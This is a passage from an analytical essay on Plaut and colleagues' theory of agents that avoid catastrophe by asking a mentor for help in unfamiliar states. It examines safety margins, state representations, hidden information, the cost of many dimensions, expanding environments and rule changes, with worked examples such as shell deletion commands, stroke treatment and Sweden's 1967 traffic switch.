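A better argument for the assumption is that the mentor will probably leave some safety margin, as most people do, partly because they cannot judge a situation exactly. In the example of the car and the cliff, L was fifty times smaller for the driver who braked at 100 metres than for the one who braked at the last safe moment.

Suppose a driver misjudges distances by up to 10 metres in either direction. Driving on becomes risky at less than 51 metres from the edge, and 51 metres may look like 61 to her, so to be safe she has to brake whenever the edge looks 61 metres away or closer. If her errors are symmetrical, she brakes at 61 metres on average. A mentor who always braked there would need L = 1/11, or about 0.09 per metre, compared with 1 per metre for a driver with perfect judgement who brakes at 51. Her own demonstrations are less regular than this, and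 on a day when the edge looks 10 metres farther away than it is, she brakes at 51 metres and leaves no margin.

A margin requires a range of states in which both actions are safe. That range tends to be narrower for experts, because they take on tasks that leave less room for error. For example, a surgeon who must remove all of a tumour next to a nerve cannot stay a centimetre away from the nerve.

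For some decisions, no such range exists. A drug that dissolves blood clots can save a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked vessel but kill one whose stroke comes from a bleed. Neither giving nor withholding the drug is safe for both patients, so even the most cautious doctor has to change the treatment exactly where the diagnosis changes. Local generalization then holds with a moderate L only if the agent's representation places the two patients far apart.

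### Can a better representation deal with abrupt risks?

Plaut concedes that assumptions like Lipschitz continuity are hard to justify when two situations are similar but only one ends in irreparable harm, such as a car crash and a near miss in which the cars pass within inches of each other. A designer can often repair the representation without knowing which states are dangerous, as long as she knows what the danger depends on and the agent can observe it.

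Suppose a software agent decides whether to run or block commands on a Unix-like computer. The command `rm -rf ./*` deletes the contents of the current folder, while `rm -rf /*` tries to delete every file on the machine. A sensible mentor runs the first and blocks the second. If the agent measures distance by the number of differing characters, the distance between the two commands is 1. Its familiarity threshold would have to be below 1, so it would ask about every command it hadn't seen before.

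The designer could instead represent each command by the files it would delete, which the agent can list before it runs anything. The first command might delete 40 files in one folder and the second several hundred thousand across the whole system, so the two commands are now far apart. The designer had to know that the harm depends on which files are deleted, but she didn't have to anticipate this particular mistake. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because one of the 40 files could be the only copy of an encryption key. The agent would notice this only if the representation also recorded which files have backups.

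In many legal systems, a person who files a claim one day late loses it for good, so the risk of continuing to work on the claim instead of filing it jumps from 0 to 1 on the last day. If the mentor is a lawyer who always files when 30 days remain, the agent would lose the claim only by copying "keep working" from a case with at least 31 days left to one with none, so L = 1/31, or about 0.03 per day, is enough. If the lawyer files on the last day, L has to be 1.

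The margin is useful only if the representation contains the number of days left. If it contained only the calendar date, two cases on the same day would look the same even if their deadlines were a year apart. As with the extra coordinate for X-ray spots, the designer needs to know where the danger is, but here she can look it up in the statute.

Two spots in a minefield can be a metre apart and look the same from above, even though only one has a mine under it. To build a representation that separated them, the designer would already have to know where the mines are. Only the mentor's caution can help. If the mentor knows that there are mines and never goes beyond the fence, and the nearest mine is 20 metres past it, L = 0.05 per metre is enough.

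A mentor who doesn't know about the mines walks straight across the field, and an agent that copies him does the same. Local generalization holds because the mentor takes the same action everywhere. The agent's regret is zero, even though both may step on a mine.

### What if the agent cannot see the relevant fact?

Two stroke patients can have the same symptoms when one has a blocked vessel and the other a bleed. If the agent receives only the symptoms, both patients are the same point in its representation. As with the CoinRun scenes that differed only in where the coin was, local generalization then requires the mentor's actions for the two patients to have the same payoff. Plaut and colleagues assume "total observability", meaning that the state contains everything relevant, and call this assumption standard but limiting.

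A fact hidden from the agent does less harm if it is also hidden from the mentor. A doctor who also sees only the symptoms treats both patients alike, so the agent loses nothing by copying her. It then performs as well as a doctor without a scanner, though such a doctor may not perform very well.

The assumption fails if the doctor looks at a scan that the agent doesn't receive. She then gives the drug to one patient and withholds it from the other, although the agent's state is the same for both. Her behaviour isn't a policy in the theory's sense, because a policy assigns a single action to each state.

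The obvious remedy is to give the agent the scan. If this is impossible, the designer can ask the doctor to base her demonstrations on the symptoms alone. Her behaviour is then a policy again and the guarantee can apply, but it compares the agent with a doctor who hasn't seen the scan.

Someone has to notice the problem first, and contradictory demonstrations are a warning sign. A doctor who treats apparently identical patients differently must be using information that the agent lacks. If one patient in ten has a hidden bleed, 29 demonstrations have a 95% chance of including at least one such patient. If the condition affects one patient in 10,000, the designer needs about 30,000 demonstrations for the same chance. The published algorithm doesn't look for contradictions, and its learning rule assumes that some policy in the class fits all the mentor's answers.

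The agent can also infer some hidden facts from earlier readings. A patient whose blood pressure has been rising for an hour is in a different situation from one with the same current reading who has been stable all day. Adding earlier readings to the state separates the two patients, but each one adds a dimension. Ten successive readings from each of three sensors make a state with 30 dimensions.

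### How long does learning take in more dimensions?

The agent asks for help on two kinds of occasion. It asks in unfamiliar states, and it also asks at randomly scheduled steps, which is how it learns the mentor's policy. With the settings that Plaut and colleagues recommend, the share of steps with a scheduled query is

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions. The bound on regret in the catastrophe model contains the same factor. Ignoring constants and all other factors, bringing it down to 0.01 takes 10^(4n+4) steps. The table also shows how long such a run would last for an agent that makes a thousand decisions per second.

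| Dimensions | Steps needed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 28 hours |
| 2 | 10¹² | 32 years |
| 3 | 10¹⁶ | 320,000 years |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³³ years |

In a run of 100 million steps, the agent would schedule queries at 1% of the steps in one dimension, 10% in three dimensions and 43% in ten.

Plaut and colleagues blame the number of queries needed to cover a high-dimensional space and their agent's lack of initial data. They expect that an initial set of demonstrations could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by querying the mentor.

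A volume calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large that set might have to be. Suppose the states fill a cube with sides of length 1, and every state should lie within 0.1 of a demonstration. In three dimensions, each demonstration covers about 0.4% of the cube, so the designer needs at least 239. In ten dimensions, each covers about a quarter of a billionth of the cube, so the minimum is about four billion.

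Fewer demonstrations are enough if the states, like many images, vary in only a few ways. Ten readings from a patient may all depend on three underlying quantities, such as blood volume, heart rate and depth of anaesthesia. The number of demonstrations needed then depends mainly on those three quantities. This is the best reason to hope the assumption is useful with rich observations.

However, the reduction has to be drastic. Compressing an image of 12,288 numbers to 30 without losing anything important would be impressive, but the same calculation with n = 30 still gives 10¹²⁴ steps. The published settings are probably practical only with one or two dimensions.

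These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and Plaut and colleagues don't prove that every algorithm needs so many steps. Knowledge about the mentor can make the number of dimensions almost irrelevant. Suppose a state consists of ten readings, but the designer knows that the mentor's action depends only on whether the first reading is above a cut-off. If that reading is uniformly distributed and independent from step to step, the earlier method of asking only when the reading falls inside the remaining gap still needs fewer than 30 queries on average in a million steps.

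### How fast may the agent's world grow?

Plaut and colleagues describe their result as a guarantee for an "unbounded" environment, meaning that they put no limit on how far apart the states can be. But the farther apart the states are, the more often the agent may have to ask for help. In the 2024 paper, they write that the number of queries "simply scales" with the largest distance between the states the agent observes. But the bound raises this distance to the nth power, where n is the number of dimensions, so doubling the distance multiplies that part of the bound by 8 in three dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

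The papers don't state how fast the region may grow before the agent can no longer become self-sufficient, but this can be derived from the published bound. Let D be the diameter of the region visited in a run of T steps. For a fixed number of actions, the bound guarantees a vanishing share of steps with a query in an unfamiliar state only if (D/ε)ⁿ grows more slowly than T.

With the published threshold, ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the term is DⁿT^(n/(n+1)). It grows more slowly than T if D grows more slowly than T^(1/(n(n+1))). (The final theorem in the 2025 paper uses a simplified bound, which gives an even stricter condition.)

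A designer who expects the region to grow can choose a larger threshold. For example, the agent could schedule queries on a fraction 1/ln T of the steps and use ε = 1/(ln T)³. If the policy class has VC dimension d, the learning rule then makes at most about d(ln T)² wrong proposals in expectation, ignoring constants and the smoothness term. The regret bound is L × d/ln T, which still shrinks to zero. The diameter can now grow as fast as T^(1/n) divided by a power of ln T. It can't grow any faster under this bound, because ε has to shrink as T grows.

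The table gives both limits and their values for a run of 10¹² steps. All the values ignore constants, and those in the last column also ignore the logarithms.

| Dimensions | Limit with the published threshold | Limit with a threshold chosen for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(1/2), or 1,000,000 | almost T, or 10¹² |
| 2 | T^(1/6), or 100 | almost T^(1/2), or 1,000,000 |
| 3 | T^(1/12), or 10 | almost T^(1/3), or 10,000 |

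The larger threshold makes learning very slow. With L = d = 1, the bound on regret is about 5% for a run of 100 million steps and still 2.7% for a run of 10¹⁶ steps. In three dimensions, the term for unfamiliar states is (D × (ln T)³)³. In runs shorter than about 25 trillion steps, except very short ones, this term exceeds T even if the diameter D stays at 1, so the bound would allow the agent to ask the mentor at every step.

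The regret bound doesn't contain D, so the agent is no less safe if the region grows too fast, but it may have to keep asking for help. This is a good way for a safety method to fail if a mentor is still available after a million steps and can answer quickly enough for the task.

The diameter also overstates novelty in some environments. If a delivery robot drives back and forth on one long road, D is large, and in two dimensions the bound counts the whole square of countryside around the road, even though the robot needs demonstrations only along the road.

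### A walk that stays unfamiliar

Counting the places that an agent actually visits avoids this exaggeration. Suppose the agent moves on an endless grid and goes to a randomly chosen neighbouring point at every step. The points are farther apart than ε, so when the agent reaches a point for the first time, it has no demonstration nearby and has to ask. The number of queries is therefore at least the number of different points it visits. (Local generalization holds automatically here, as it does whenever states are at least a fixed distance apart.)

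The chance that such an agent reaches a new point at step t equals the chance that a random walk has not returned to its start within t steps. This is because the agent's current point is new if the walk, traced backwards from that point, never returns to it, and a reversed random walk is also a random walk.

Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a line or a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually. In three dimensions, the probability of returning is only about 34%. An agent walking randomly in three dimensions therefore reaches a new point on about 66% of its steps, however long it has been walking.

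In one dimension, the expected number of different points visited in T steps is about √(8T/π). In two dimensions it is about πT/ln(8T), which is asymptotically equal to the πT/ln T that Dvoretzky and Erdős established in 1951. The table shows the resulting share of steps at which the agent has to ask because the point is new.

| Dimensions | After a million steps | After 10¹² steps |
|---|---|---|
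| 1 | 0.16% | 0.00016% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 66% | 66% |

In two dimensions, the share tends to zero, but it takes more than 10¹³⁵ steps to fall to 1%. In three dimensions, an agent never becomes self-sufficient. A larger threshold helps only temporarily, because ε has to shrink as runs get longer and eventually falls below any spacing.

Few real agents wander like this. A surgical robot works in the same few operating rooms, and a delivery robot returns to its depot every evening, so they encounter familiar situations far more often than an agent on an endless grid does. The example better fits an agent that explores, such as one that browses the web by following random links or one that works on a long research project in which each result leads to a new question.

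### How smoothness limits novelty

The version of the theorem for policy classes with finite VC dimension excludes this random walk because it requires σ-smooth states, whose probabilities never exceed 1/σ times those under the baseline distribution. In three dimensions, the agent moves to each of its six neighbours with probability 1/6, so the baseline must give every point the agent can reach a probability of at least σ/6. Since these probabilities add up to at most 1, there can be at most 6/σ such points. For σ = 0.1, the agent could reach at most 60 points. Only the version for finite Littlestone dimension allows the random walk, because it lets states arrive in any order.

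The same reasoning applies to other environments. Any fixed baseline concentrates nearly all its probability in some bounded region. If the probability outside that region is 0.001 and σ is 0.1, on average at most 1% of the agent's steps can fall outside it. Choosing a large enough region lowers this limit further.

Smoothness can therefore replace the condition on the diameter. Plaut and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their proof, which limits the queries in unfamiliar states by counting how many states more than ε apart fit into the visited region. Under the earlier settings with ε = 1/(ln T)³, the number of clearly different states in a ball of radius ln T around a fixed point is at most a constant times a power of ln T, which is far below T in long runs. The share of steps outside the ball tends to zero, because the baseline gives less and less probability to states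 that far out. The agent's query rate therefore tends to zero, even if a few extreme states make the diameter enormous.

However, smoothness is itself a strong assumption about an open-ended world. The baseline is fixed for the whole run, so it has to give a reasonable probability to every kind of state that ever becomes common. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.0001 to operations with an instrument that nobody has invented yet. If surgeons later use this instrument in every operation, σ can be at most 0.0001.

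In the bound on regret, the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)) multiplies a term 1/σ, which is now at least 10,000. With one dimension, L = 1 and 100 million steps, this term alone makes the bound about 100, although a probability can't exceed 1. It would take about 10²⁴ steps to bring the bound down to 1%. The theorem permits the new instrument but gives no useful guarantee for an agent that encounters it.

### What if the world changes its rules?

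Plaut argues that novelty is inevitable because the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet a situation that was impossible when its designers trained it. The theory allows payoffs to change only if the mentor's policy and L stay the same.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Keeping left at a junction where it had been safe the day before could now be fatal, even with the same traffic. A sensible mentor changes her behaviour overnight, but in the theory she can do this only if the state contains some information about the date.

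Adding a coordinate that is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards would solve the problem. Saturday's junctions would then be at least 1 away from Sunday's, so L = 1 is enough to allow for the change in the rule. On Sunday morning, every junction is unfamiliar to the agent, so it asks again. As with the X-ray spots, the designer only needs to know that something has changed.

If the rules keep changing, the agent can't become fully self-sufficient. Suppose they change every million steps, and the agent needs about 1,000 queries each time before its surroundings are familiar again. Its query rate then settles at around 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues aim for a rate that tends to zero, but many hospitals or airlines would probably be content with 0.1%.

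Repeated changes also weaken the bound on regret, because the agent has to learn the mentor's policy again each time. If the rules after each change have nothing in common with earlier ones, the VC dimension of the policy class rises from d to 2d after one change and to 100d after 99, and the bound on regret grows in proportion. If changes occur at a constant frequency, this growth outweighs the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the bound gets worse in longer runs instead of improving. Most real changes are much less radical. After the Swedish switch, drivers still had to stop for pedestrians and brake earlier on ice, and much of what they had learned about turning and overtaking still applied in mirror image.

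A change the agent isn't told about is more dangerous than a frequent one. Without the extra coordinate, Sunday's junction looks the same as Saturday's, so the agent treats it as familiar and keeps left. The scheduled queries would eventually reveal the new rule, but if they occur on 1% of the agent's steps, the first one comes after about a hundred steps on average.
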